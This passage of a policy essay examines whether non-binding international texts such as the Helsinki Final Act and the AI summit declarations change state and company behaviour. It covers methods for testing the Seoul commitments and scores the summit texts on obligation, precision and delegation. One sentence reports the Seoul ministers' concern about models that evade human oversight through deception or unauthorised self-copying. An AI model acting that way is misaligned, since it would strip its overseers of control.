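In *The Helsinki Effect*, Thomas (2001) argues that the norms in the Helsinki Final Act contributed directly to the end of communist rule in Eastern Europe. Communist governments signed because they wanted recognition and better relations with the West, and they did not expect to have to comply. Dissidents then used the text as a common platform. Their appeals reached Western legislators and campaigners, who pressed their governments to make human rights part of East-West diplomacy. This made repression more damaging for communist leaders who wanted the benefits of good relations. Opposition networks survived that might otherwise have disappeared. By the late 1980s reformers in Moscow were using the same language, and when the crisis came, people were ready to negotiate a peaceful transfer of power.

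Sceptics point to how badly the dissidents fared in the meantime. The movement seriously threatened communist rule only in Poland, according to CEPA, a think tank, and the government there imposed martial law in December 1981. By 1984 almost every notable Soviet dissident was in prison or in exile, or had died. Orlov was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp followed by five in exile. Poland is also a difficult example for Thomas because the independent trade union Solidarity grew out of strikes over living standards and could draw on the support of the Catholic Church. The dissidents with the largest following based their main demand on binding law, since the first of the strikers' 21 demands in Gdańsk in 1980 was for free trade unions and cited a labour convention that Poland had ratified.

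The fall of Eastern Europe's communist governments in 1989 also has simpler explanations. The Soviet economy had been stagnating for years, the arms race strained it further, and the price of its oil exports collapsed in 1986. Poland and Hungary owed Western creditors more than they could comfortably repay. Above all, Mikhail Gorbachev decided not to send troops to save the allied governments, although his predecessors had done so in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. Once it was clear that Soviet troops would not intervene, those governments had few other ways to stay in power.

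Thomas does not deny that other causes mattered, and some of them are compatible with his argument. CEPA quotes the view that Gorbachev could present his reforms as carrying out principles the Soviet Union had already accepted. But it is hard to tell whether the Final Act influenced Gorbachev or just gave him a respectable justification for what he wanted to do anyway.

Comparing countries gives some evidence against the strongest version of the Helsinki effect. Albania refused to sign the Final Act, and its communist government still fell, though later than the others. Romania signed, but its security forces shot demonstrators in December 1989. Signing was therefore neither necessary for a communist government to fall nor enough to make its fall peaceful. The cases are not independent, however, since Albanians could watch what was happening in neighbouring countries.

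A more modest version of the argument still holds. Economic problems explain why the system was in trouble, and Gorbachev's restraint explains why it fell when it did. Neither explains why Czechoslovakia had an organised group with an international reputation ready to take over, or why Havel was president by the end of the year. The Final Act probably contributed to both. Charter 77 could have relied on the covenants alone, so the Final Act's distinctive contribution, more than its wording, may have been the series of meetings that gave Western governments a regular occasion to ask about people in prison.

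The Helsinki Final Act is also an odd example of soft law growing into hard law, because it never became binding. Its successors, including the documents the same states adopted in Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991, went much further on elections and the rule of law but were not legally binding either. The new democracies took on binding duties by joining the European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty already in force when the Helsinki talks began. Helsinki is evidence that a non-binding text can affect what states do, but not that such texts become binding.

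### Two texts that hardened and one that did not

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in December 1948, with no votes against and eight abstentions. The declaration was non-binding, but its drafters had planned it as the first part of a larger package, and the Assembly asked them the same day to draft a binding covenant. That work took until 1966. Western and communist governments disagreed about whether economic rights belonged beside civil and political ones, and the UN eventually adopted two covenants, which came into force in 1976. The United States had led the work on the declaration, with Eleanor Roosevelt as chair, but announced in 1953 that it would not join the covenants. Other states finished them anyway, and newly independent countries in Asia and Africa played a growing part.

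Rules on trade in dangerous chemicals took half as long to become binding. In the 1980s rich countries were exporting pesticides that they had banned at home, often to places where officials had no means of assessing them. Campaigners wanted a rule of prior informed consent, under which an exporter could not ship such a chemical until the importing government had agreed to receive it. Two UN bodies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the Environment Programme, added the procedure to their voluntary codes in 1989 and ran it together. The European Community wrote it into its own law in 1992, and governments at the Rio Earth Summit that year called for a binding instrument. They adopted the Rotterdam Convention in 1998, and it came into force in 2004. Officials had been using the procedure for years, so the negotiators had the kind of learning Abbott and Snidal describe to draw on, and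 knew roughly what the procedure would cost and where it broke down.

The same Earth Summit produced the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally Binding Authoritative Statement". The leaders of the G7 had called for a forest convention in 1990. Malaysia, India and other developing countries refused because they saw it as an attempt by countries that had already cut down their own forests to control the use of everyone else's, so governments settled for the principles. They then discussed forests in a UN panel, later in a forum and, from 2000, in a permanent forum. In 2007 they agreed on another non-binding text. There is still no global forest treaty, 34 years after Rio.

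The forest talks had much of what people usually recommend. Rich countries sponsored the idea of a treaty, environmental groups followed the subject closely, and officials met regularly for decades. But the talks lacked agreement on who would bear the cost. This fits Shaffer and Pollack's argument, and the other cases roughly fit it too.

| Text | Who used or promoted it | Follow-up | Conflict between states | Result |
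|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Declaration (1948) | The United States at first, later newly independent states | A mandate to draft a covenant | Considerable | Two treaties after 18 years |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975) | Dissidents in the East, the US Congress | Review meetings | Severe | No treaty, some influence on events |
| Prior informed consent (1989) | Campaigners, two UN bodies, the European Community | A working procedure, then treaty talks | Limited | Treaty after nine years |
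| Forest Principles (1992) | Environmental groups, the G7 | Permanent UN talks | Severe | No treaty after 34 years |

Four cases cannot prove much, particularly since scholars forget most of the texts that had no effect. Still, they suggest that regular meetings are not enough. The two texts that led to binding rules came with an instruction to negotiate them, and the negotiators had either limited disagreements or a great deal of time. Helsinki suggests that where a treaty is out of reach, a text can still have some effect if people inside a country can quote it and a powerful government abroad will take up their complaints. That government need not be consistent. *The Foreign Policy of Internal Politics* describes how the Reagan administration used human rights to discredit the Soviet Union while ignoring similar abuses in Latin America.

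### Which of these conditions AI declarations meet

Ninety countries have endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, well above the tipping point of a third of the UN's members, or 65. But endorsing a list of themes is a much smaller step than the ones Finnemore and Sikkink counted, which were giving women the vote and supporting a specific ban. The critical states for frontier AI are the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Both signed at Bletchley and New Delhi, but they have jointly accepted only that the risks deserve attention, and have not agreed to any particular limit on what a developer may do.

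AI declarations get some follow-up, since each summit has led to another. But AI summits don't routinely review what signatories have done, which was an official part of the agenda at Belgrade and Madrid, and each host has chosen a new theme. The G7's code of conduct comes closer to such a review, because the OECD publishes reports in which companies describe how they follow it.

People who want to hold a signatory to its word need a definite promise to quote. The Seoul company commitments are the most useful text for this. A journalist can ask a company where its promised safety framework is, much as Orlov's group could ask why a family had not received its exit visas. The New Delhi Declaration is less definite, so it would be difficult to accuse a government of breaking it.

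None of the summit declarations has had a reliable sponsor. Even Britain, which launched the series, did not sign the Paris statement, and neither did the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink would at least notice that Britain gave reasons for not signing. Governments do not usually explain themselves when they see nothing wrong with ignoring a declaration.

Unlike the Universal Declaration and the chemicals procedure, the summit declarations also lack an instruction to negotiate a treaty. And the conflict over costs looks more like the one over forests than the one over pesticides. The United States and China are competing for the lead in AI, and many developing countries care more about getting access to it than about restraining those who already have it. If Shaffer and Pollack are right, a general treaty is unlikely to grow out of texts like these, although individual provisions may still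 pass into national law, as some already have.

Commitments on narrower subjects have a better chance of becoming binding. Finnemore and Sikkink report that norms spread most easily when they are clear and protect vulnerable people from bodily harm, especially if the causal chain is short. The catastrophes discussed at Bletchley involve enormous bodily harm, but the causal chain is long and experts dispute most of its steps. Harm to children from chatbots or faked images is much easier to trace. Delegations at the UN's Geneva meeting already seemed to agree that children need protection from it, and a binding international rule on AI may well start with that protection.

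## The view that signatories would have acted anyway, and how to test it

Critics think AI declarations do harm, and defenders think they do good. On the third view, the declarations have little effect either way, because they mostly record what the signatories already planned to do.

### Why good compliance may be poor evidence

By the early 1990s several scholars of international law had concluded that states generally keep to their treaties, even though other states rarely punish breaches. They inferred that punishment matters little. They argued that when a state does break a treaty, the cause is usually vague wording, weak administration or changed circumstances, and that discussion and technical help work better than sanctions.

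Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance with treaties is high but dispute what others infer from it. They think compliance is high because most treaties ask for only small departures from what states would have done without them. They imagine a school board member who supports cuts to music budgets and wants to know whether the orchestras have got worse. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras with less rehearsal time may have switched to easier pieces, which a count of mistakes would not show. Governments likewise choose what their treaties require, and they rarely put much effort into negotiating one that they expect to keep breaking.

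Downs and colleagues therefore judged a treaty by its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe that directly, so they suggested estimating it from the situation when states signed, or from the trend in the years before. By this measure, several famous agreements look shallow. The interim agreement from the first American-Soviet arms talks froze land-based missile launchers at the number each side already had or was building. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before governments had ratified the Montreal Protocol. However, governments tightened that protocol several times after 1987, so an agreement that starts shallow can become deep.

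Deep commitments are hard to sustain without enforcement because, as commitments deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperating. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that start with tariffs of 100 percent. A threat to suspend the treaty for two periods after a breach is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even a threat to suspend it forever cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on their assumptions, but trade policy has followed the pattern. Governments made retaliation easier when they agreed on deeper cuts and created the World Trade Organization.

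The treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles is an awkward case for this argument because it was deep and had no provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues answered that the political system that would have kept the missiles no longer existed. But the two sides signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union collapsed.

The Seoul company commitments carry no penalties, so if this view is right, companies will keep the easy promises, such as publishing a safety framework, and break the hard ones. A company's record on a hard promise, such as declining to release a profitable model because its risks are too high, would be a better test than its record on an easy one.

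### The dispute over IMF Article VIII

Members of the International Monetary Fund decide for themselves when to accept Article VIII of its founding agreement. A country that accepts it promises not to restrict payments to foreigners for imports and other current transactions. The political scientist Beth Simmons reported in 2000 that signatories were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose such restrictions than comparable countries that had not signed. She argued that signing put a government's reputation with the markets at stake.

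In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, Von Stein (2005) used the same data, which cover up to 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, to examine the years before each signature. About four years before signing, 70 percent of future signatories had restrictions, but shortly before signing only 31 percent did. Part of the explanation is that the Fund usually encourages countries to lift their restrictions before suggesting that they sign.

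This is a selection effect, a difference between signatories and non-signatories that existed before signing and can be mistaken for an effect of signing. Von Stein compares it to a drug trial in which people choose whether to take the drug. If the sick take it, a doctor can't learn whether the drug works by comparing them afterwards with the healthy people who declined.

Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as economic growth. A government's enthusiasm for free markets is harder to measure, and it probably makes a government both more likely to sign and less likely to restrict payments. Von Stein dealt with this by linking equations, which in simplified form are:

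tendency to sign = measured factors + *u*

tendency to restrict = measured factors + *e*

*u* and *e* stand for everything von Stein could not measure. If they are negatively correlated, the unmeasured factors that lead a government to sign also lead it to restrict less, and an ordinary comparison wrongly attributes that restraint to the signature. Von Stein estimated the correlation among signatories at −0.53. After allowing for it, she found that signing made restrictions 13 percent less likely in the first year after a country had lifted them, and hardly less likely after that.

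She still thought Article VIII was useful because qualifying takes effort, which keeps out governments that do not intend to comply. A signature is therefore a signal to markets that a government intends to comply. In her terms, the commitment screens countries rather than constraining them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both attract governments that mostly expect to comply and give them more to lose if they stop complying when conditions get worse. They also read the earlier drop in restrictions differently. A government that plans to sign may lift its restrictions in advance to make sure it can manage without them, in which case the treaty caused the change even though the change came first.

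They also found a serious statistical fault in von Stein's model. It included a variable that identified signatories almost perfectly, which makes estimates from this type of model unreliable. When they removed the correction for selection, the estimated effect rose only from 10 points to 14 for countries that had restricted payments in the past year, and from 13 to 16 for those a year further on. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 points therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

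Simmons and Hopkins preferred matching, which pairs each signatory with a non-signatory that looked similar beforehand. They took 66 signings and searched for partners among 1,634 six-year periods in which a country had not signed. Most of these periods were unsuitable because the countries' circumstances gave them an average 2 percent chance of signing, against 43 percent for the signatories. They matched 42 to 47 of the signatories, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. A year after signing, these countries were 24 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their partners, with a margin of error from 4 to 43 points.

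The two estimates may apply to different countries. The signatories that were matched with a partner had barely changed before signing, with restrictions in place 70.5 percent of the time four years before signing and 65.9 percent just before. Countries that had already reformed, which matter most to von Stein's argument, probably dropped out because they had no match. And because the Fund seldom let a country sign while it still had restrictions, some of the 24 points may reflect that condition for signing rather than the fear of breaking a promise.

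At Seoul, companies could sign first and write a framework later, so their signatures did little to distinguish serious companies from the rest. But the puzzle about timing also applies to AI. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the companies' commitments. It may have planned to publish then anyway, or hurried to have something ready for the summit.

### Empty promises on human rights

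Governments find it easier to ignore a human rights treaty than a trade agreement, because mistreating their own citizens does not directly harm other states and so gives them little reason to retaliate. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, Hathaway (2002) studied genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation in 166 countries over nearly forty years. Countries that had ratified the treaties generally had better records. But when she controlled for war, wealth, democracy, each country's record the year before and other factors, she found no treaty that was reliably associated with better practice and several that seemed to be associated with worse practice.

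The worst results depended on whether Hathaway controlled for lasting differences between countries. The Genocide Convention looked harmful only with that control, and the UN torture convention only without it. She also found some evidence that full democracies behaved better after ratifying. She explained the rest by arguing that ratification takes little effort and earns a government credit, which can relieve the pressure for more demanding reforms. She warned that governments with bad records might be more eager to ratify, or that outsiders might learn more about abuses in countries that had ratified.

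Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result for 153 states between 1976 and 1999 and called it the "paradox of empty promises". They scored repression on a five-point scale, mostly from the US State Department's annual reports. By their estimates, an average autocracy with no links to international non-governmental organisations had a 32 percent chance of practising widespread repression if it had ratified none of six major UN treaties, and 46 percent if it had ratified all six. With strong links to such organisations, the figures were 24 and 37 percent. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui concluded that governments make the promises for show but campaigners then hold them to their word, much as the Moscow Helsinki Group tried to. Their data don't show campaigners doing this, however, because the study measured links only by counting the international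 organisations that a country's citizens belonged to.

The main criticism of this research is that its scores hide real improvements. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, argued that this happens because monitors have changed the standard to which they hold governments. If monitors become stricter, a government that behaves equally badly in 1980 and 1999 gets a worse score in 1999, by which time it has probably ratified more treaties. After correcting the scores, Fariss found that ratification was associated with more respect for human rights. Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, also found an improvement on average, especially in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies.

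Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui foresaw part of the problem. In a random sample of 15 states, they found that the State Department's reports on torture did not systematically become longer or more detailed after ratification. But monitors can apply stricter standards without writing longer reports. One of Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's own results supports Fariss. The harmful effect of ratification was no longer statistically significant once they allowed for changes that affected every country in the same year, and stricter monitoring would be such a change.

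Anyone who scores AI companies could make the same mistake. If researchers examine companies more closely each year, a company can improve and still look worse.

### Estimating what would have happened

The effect of signing is the difference between what a signatory did and what it would have done if the commitment had not existed. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, so researchers have to estimate it.

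Difference-in-differences uses the change among non-signatories over the same period:

effect = (signatories after − signatories before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose that the share of companies with a published safety framework changed as follows. The numbers are invented.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Other companies | 10% | 25% | 15 points |

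The estimate is 30 − 15 = 15 points. Comparing the two groups only at the end would give 45 points, and looking only at the change among signatories would give 30. The formula removes any constant gap between the groups and any change that affects both equally.

The calculation does not correct for differences in the groups' existing trends. It assumes that without the commitment the signatories would also have gained 15 points and reached 55 percent. But perhaps they were mostly large companies whose safety teams had already begun drafting, and they would have reached 70 percent anyway. The true effect would then be zero, and the extra 15 points would be a selection effect. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before anyone signed, although the dispute over Article VIII shows that they may disagree about what an early change means.

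The formula can also underestimate the effect. If non-signatories publish frameworks because the signatories have made it normal, the researcher subtracts part of what the commitment achieved. Defenders would expect such imitation in a norm cascade. Hathaway similarly allowed that human rights treaties may have improved practice everywhere, including in countries that never ratified them.

Matching would compare signatories with non-signatories of similar size and with similar safety staff, where neither had a framework at the start. This works only if the researcher can measure everything important that affects both signing the commitment and publishing a framework. A chief executive's private views on AI risk could affect both, and they are hard to measure.

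Where no single company is a good match, a researcher can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several non-signatories that tracked the signatory closely before it signed. Economists used this method to estimate the effect of a Californian tobacco control programme, comparing California with a weighted average of other states. The method needs a long run of measurements from before the signing, such as how much safety testing a company reported for each model. It doesn't work for an outcome that happens only once, such as publishing a framework, because there is nothing to track beforehand.

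Process tracing follows a single decision through drafts, minutes, budgets and interviews. A memo from June 2024 asking for staff to meet the Seoul deadline would be good evidence that the commitment mattered, while a nearly finished draft from March 2024 would count against it. But companies choose which documents to release, and they have reasons to misstate why they acted. A company that wants to please a government may credit the commitment, and one that wants to look responsible may say it had always planned to act.

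Bunching, an unusual cluster of actions just before a deadline, is simpler to detect. If companies publish about one framework a month and then six in the fortnight before a summit, the deadline probably influenced them. But it may have affected only the timing, since a company that published in February might otherwise have published in June.

### What makes AI companies hard to study

Only about twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments, too few for precise estimates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 12 of 16 signatories (75 percent) and 2 of 6 other companies (33 percent) published a framework. If signing made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the signatories' favour about one time in ten. Simmons and Hopkins had more than forty pairs of countries, and their estimate still had a very wide margin of error.

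Comparable companies that signed nothing are rarer still. Adobe, Apple, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI were not among the 16 at Seoul, but all six had signed or were about to sign the White House commitments. Several don't compete to build the most capable models. DeepSeek and Alibaba build advanced models and were not among the 16 either, but they answer to a different government from most signatories.

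Early and late signatories also differ. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on the commitments and found that the six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All six had signed in the first round, in July 2023. Their scores could reflect early signing, forum membership or the resources of a leading developer. These nearly always occur together, so no statistical method can separate their effects.

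New laws also make it harder to isolate the effect of the commitments. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, less than three months after Seoul, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply a year later. A company that published a framework in between may have been preparing for the Act.

Much of the relevant behaviour is also private. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had disclosed, and acknowledged that a company might protect its model weights well but not disclose this for security reasons. They recommended that companies publish a report some time after making a commitment, such as six months, partly to clarify whether the commitment had changed their behaviour.

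### A feasible study of the Seoul commitments

Researchers could still learn a fair amount from the Seoul company commitments, because signatories made a specific promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A good study would cover the period from mid-2023 to that summit, before most of the new legal duties applied, and record month by month which companies had published a framework. It would define in advance what counts as a framework, using the elements that the Seoul text requires. Where possible, the people judging the documents would not know which companies had signed.

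Companies that had a framework before the Seoul commitments need separate treatment. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the commitments cannot have caused them to publish one, although they may have led to revisions. The most informative companies are those that had no published framework when they signed.

The companies that joined after May 2024 provide the best comparison. Because they eventually signed, they probably resemble the original 16 more than companies that never signed do. A researcher could compare them with the original signatories up to the date each one joined, then see whether their behaviour changed afterwards. This requires knowing when each company agreed, which may be earlier than when the British government updated its list. Von Stein's problem would also remain, though to a lesser degree, because a company might have waited to join until its framework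 was almost ready.

Another test is to compare what signatories and non-signatories published just before the deadline. If only signatories rushed to publish in January and early February 2025, the promise is a better explanation than the general publicity around the summit. If both groups did, publicity or the coming EU rules would explain the rush equally well. The researchers could also look at activities that appear in the White House commitments but not in the Seoul text, such as support for training workers. If companies announced many of those at the same time, that would suggest they were holding back good news to announce around the Paris summit.

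A researcher could then interview current and former staff to find out when drafting began and who asked for it. So few companies signed that the researcher could attempt this for every one that had no framework at the time. The results would support the third view if most of these companies had drafts under way before May 2024 and published frameworks at about the same rate as similar non-signatories. The results would count against it if companies that had never considered a framework wrote one in the last weeks before the Paris summit, following the Seoul text point by point.

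Either result would cover only whether companies publish frameworks. To find out whether a framework ever stopped a company from releasing a dangerous model, researchers would need to know which models the company held back and why, and companies rarely disclose this.

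## What the texts oblige anyone to do

In many sentences of the summit texts, the signatories only recognise, welcome or affirm something. They promise no action there, so they have no promise to break, although officials and journalists usually call the texts commitments. Researchers therefore have to work out what a signatory promised before they can check whether it kept its word.

### The three scales in detail

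The scales of obligation, precision and delegation that Abbott and Snidal used come from a companion paper they wrote with three colleagues. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, list the signs that place a text higher or lower on each scale. In shortened form they are:

| Scale | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The parties deny any intention to bind themselves legally, or only make recommendations | A binding text with escape clauses or conditions | An unconditional legal duty |
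| Precision | Nobody could tell whether a party has complied | The parties have broad discretion | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain |
| Delegation | A forum where the parties negotiate | A body that monitors and publicises, or mediates | A court or agency whose decisions bind the parties |

Obligation means whether a text is legally binding, regardless of how firmly it is worded. The UN General Assembly often adopts declarations with unconditional wording, but it has no power to make law. A treaty, by contrast, can be binding but weakly worded. IMF members, for example, have a legal duty only to "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. A state that breaks a treaty may owe reparation to the states it has harmed, whereas a state that ignores the nonbinding Forest Principles faces only criticism and political pressure.

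A text can score high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against atmospheric nuclear tests is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to a third party. The Helsinki Final Act is moderately precise and scores low on the other two. Abbott and colleagues place the G7 near the bottom on all three.

Vagueness is a bigger problem in international agreements than in national law. A national law can require "due care" because courts will decide, case by case, what that means. Few international agreements have a court to interpret them, so the governments that a vague rule is meant to restrain usually decide for themselves what it means.

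### One clause, verb by verb

The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) contains what is probably the most specific promise governments have made about frontier AI at any of the summits. It is the ministers' plan to work out when a risk becomes severe. The main phrases, in order, are:

- "We acknowledge the need" and "we recognise the need". The ministers state two beliefs, one about advancing the science of AI safety and the other about turning it into practical measures. Neither requires them to act.
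- "We plan to collaborate". The ministers now describe something they will do, but a plan is weaker than a commitment. All 27 countries and the EU will act together, and no government has the lead.
- "to identify thresholds" and "to define" dangerous capabilities. This is the actual work. It is fairly concrete, because an outsider could tell whether a list of thresholds exists.
- "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". The ministers hope to produce something, which will be a proposal, for somebody unnamed to consider.
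- "in advance of the AI Action Summit in France". This gives a real date, February 2025, but it applies only to the ambition.

Nobody is assigned to check compliance with the clause. If no proposals had appeared by February, it would have been hard to accuse any one government of breaking it, since each could say that it had planned to collaborate and the others had not. The ministers could instead have written that each government shall publish its own thresholds by 1 February 2025, and that the OECD shall report which have done so. The work would have been much the same, but each government would have had its own duty, with a deadline and a reviewer.

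Elsewhere the ministers used the stronger phrase "we are committed" four times, always under the headings of innovation and inclusivity, about matters such as AI education and access to AI resources for small firms and researchers. Under the heading of safety, they used the verbs "recognise", "encourage", "plan" and "aim". Abbott and colleagues point out that states choose their wording with care, which suggests that states think it makes a difference, though this pattern may be an accident of drafting.

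The British government described the result less carefully in its press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which announced that 27 nations "commit to work together" on those risks. Someone who read only the release would think the governments had promised more than they had.

### The five texts compared

No published study appears to have scored the summit texts on the three scales, so the scores below are the author's own judgments, and readers could reasonably disagree with some of them. The New Delhi quotations come from the summary in CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026). The rest are from the texts themselves.

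| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Low: "we resolve to support" | Low: "as appropriate act" | Low: "look forward to meeting again" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement (2024) | Low: "plan to collaborate" | Low: "with the ambition of" | Low: "proposals for consideration" |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | Low: "voluntary commitments" | Middle: "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" | Low: "how, if at all" |
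| Paris statement (2025) | Low: "identified priorities" | Low: "launched concrete actions" | Low: "promote coordination" |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | Low: "voluntary and non-binding" | Low: "voluntary guiding principles" | Low: "voluntary collaborative platform" |

EU records confirm the Paris statement's low score for obligation. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that all member governments voted to endorse the statement as an "NBI", the EU's abbreviation for a non-binding instrument. They finished voting on 6 February, four days before the summit opened.

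Only the companies' text scores above low on anything. In AGORA's copy, the companies "undertake" to act and repeatedly say what they "will" do, while the governments mostly resolve, plan and encourage. Those verbs do not raise the score for obligation, because the companies describe the commitments as voluntary in the same sentence. The text is more precise than the others because it names the companies and specifies a document for each to publish, a date and what the document should contain. The companies also added that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

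However, most of that precision concerns the paperwork. Each company decides for itself how much risk is too much and whether a model has reached that point. It can change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it can withhold commercially sensitive details. A company with high enough thresholds would never have to act on its promise not to develop a model whose risks it cannot keep below them, even though that promise sounds absolute. The score is in the middle because of these gaps.

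The texts delegate little authority to third parties. The companies promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing their models, so a company that involved nobody could keep the promise by saying so. B360 Nepal's *AI Action Summit calls for human centric approach* quotes the passage in which the Paris summit signatories named international cooperation as a priority, but the passage gives no third party the authority to interpret what they signed. The Bletchley signatories supported a research network, and the ministers at Seoul backed further scientific reports on AI risk. Both provide evidence about the technology, but neither has a mandate to judge whether governments are doing what they said they would.

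On these scores, the state declarations resemble the G7 in the ranking by Abbott and colleagues, and the companies' text is closer to the Helsinki Final Act. Abbott and colleagues also class the Forest Principles as precise, so precision does not guarantee that a treaty will follow.

### Stronger until Seoul, then weaker

The texts rate the same on the legal scales as they did in 2023, but their wording has changed. In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, the signatories "resolve" four times, each time to cooperate, support research or keep talking. They use "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times, including in the phrase about acting on frontier risks.

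Six months later, the ministers at the AI Seoul Summit described the dangers much more precisely. They cited models that could help non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight through deception or by copying themselves without permission. They also attached a date to their plan. Their statement and the companies' text from the day before were the most precise about severe risks.

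At Paris, the signatories switched to describing what they had already done. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada, they say that they "have identified priorities and launched concrete actions" to serve the public interest and narrow digital divides. That claim may or may not be true, but it does not commit any government to future action. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces a note in which the signatories also limited the statement to civil uses of AI and described this as the approach of earlier summits.

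The New Delhi signatories mainly referred to voluntary projects. CADE lists a charter on spreading access to AI, a "commons" for sharing examples of its use, another for tools that make it trustworthy, and a network of scientific institutions. The text is weaker on safety than Seoul's, but the subject had changed. The New Delhi signatories arguably went further on access to AI than those at Bletchley, because they pointed to projects that poorer countries could join, while the Bletchley signatories merely welcomed policies that could help developing countries.

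### Floridi's verdicts on each text

Floridi's four indicators overlap with the three scales, but he also looks for signs that further steps will follow a text, such as a review or a timetable for a binding successor. He finds none of the four in the New Delhi Declaration or in UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. He discusses the other texts more briefly, noting that Bletchley set up no institution and had no timeline for follow-up, Seoul assigned no regulatory responsibilities, and Paris broadened participation but added no means of enforcement. He therefore calls all these texts substitutive.

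Some of these verdicts are open to dispute. The Bletchley signatories gave 2024 as the year of their next meeting and mentioned "future international AI Safety Summits", which a generous reader could count as a review mechanism. But they did not say that anyone would use the meeting to review what they had done, so Floridi is probably right on this point.

Floridi's argument is weaker for Seoul. He credits the ministers' statement with securing promises from AI developers, but those promises are in a separate document. On its own, the companies' text clearly meets two of his indicators. It gives specific responsibilities to 16 named companies, and it requires each to publish a framework and be open about its implementation. It may meet a third, because the companies promise to keep reviewing their internal arrangements. It does not prepare for a binding text. But Floridi draws a firm conclusion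 only about texts that meet none of the indicators, so he leaves open the status of a text that meets two or three.

Floridi could reply that a company's safety policy is no better than a declaration if the company assesses its own compliance. He thinks companies' promises can substitute for regulation just as much as governments' promises can, since companies can cite them as evidence that regulation is unnecessary. But that claim is about how companies use their policies, and his indicators cover only the content of the text.

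UNESCO's recommendation is another doubtful case. Floridi writes that it creates no monitoring mechanism, but the recommendation has a chapter on monitoring and evaluation. He could fairly call that chapter weak, but his standard is only some duty to monitor or report, "however minimal".

### How researchers code AI rules

The largest recent attempt to code obligations in AI policy is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It covers national rules in places that matter in AI policy but have no frontier developer, among them the EU, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It excludes voluntary industry commitments and non-binding international texts, so it scores none of the five documents above. It also leaves out the Council of Europe's convention, which is binding but contains nothing specific to general-purpose AI.

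Schwab and colleagues found 382 relevant provisions in 101 documents, and for each one they recorded the legal force of the document separately from the force of the wording. By wording, the provisions divide as follows:

| Wording | Provisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation ("should") | 181 | 47% |
| Requirement ("must") or standing mandate for an institution | 121 | 32% |
| Prohibition ("shall not") | 64 | 17% |
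| Reporting duty | 9 | 2% |
| Permission | 7 | 2% |

Only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Most of the 94 that use "must" are in documents that create no enforceable duty, so national policy often combines firm verbs with weak legal status, as the companies' Seoul text does. But Schwab and colleagues counted 55 of the "should" recommendations as enforceable soft law because the body that issued them has enforcement powers.

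The test for rules on reporting serious incidents was stricter. A complete rule had to say who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens to someone who fails to report. Of 27 such provisions, only three stated both a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. The companies' promise to publish a safety framework has a deadline but no stated consequence for missing it.

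Strictly worded bans were not monitored more closely either. Of the 39 absolute bans in the sample, 27 had no method of detecting a breach, a much higher proportion than among conditional bans. Schwab and colleagues explain that absolute bans are mostly in criminal statutes, which rely on complaints and ordinary policing, and in ethics charters, which rely on reputation. Conditional bans tend to belong to regulatory systems that already have supervisors.

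In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) studied what bodies such as the EU, the OECD and UNESCO think successful AI would be. They coded 13 documents by subject, both manually and with software that groups sentences by topic. This method can show that many documents mention accountability, but it does not measure whether anyone has a duty to be accountable.

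### Would another reader give the same scores?

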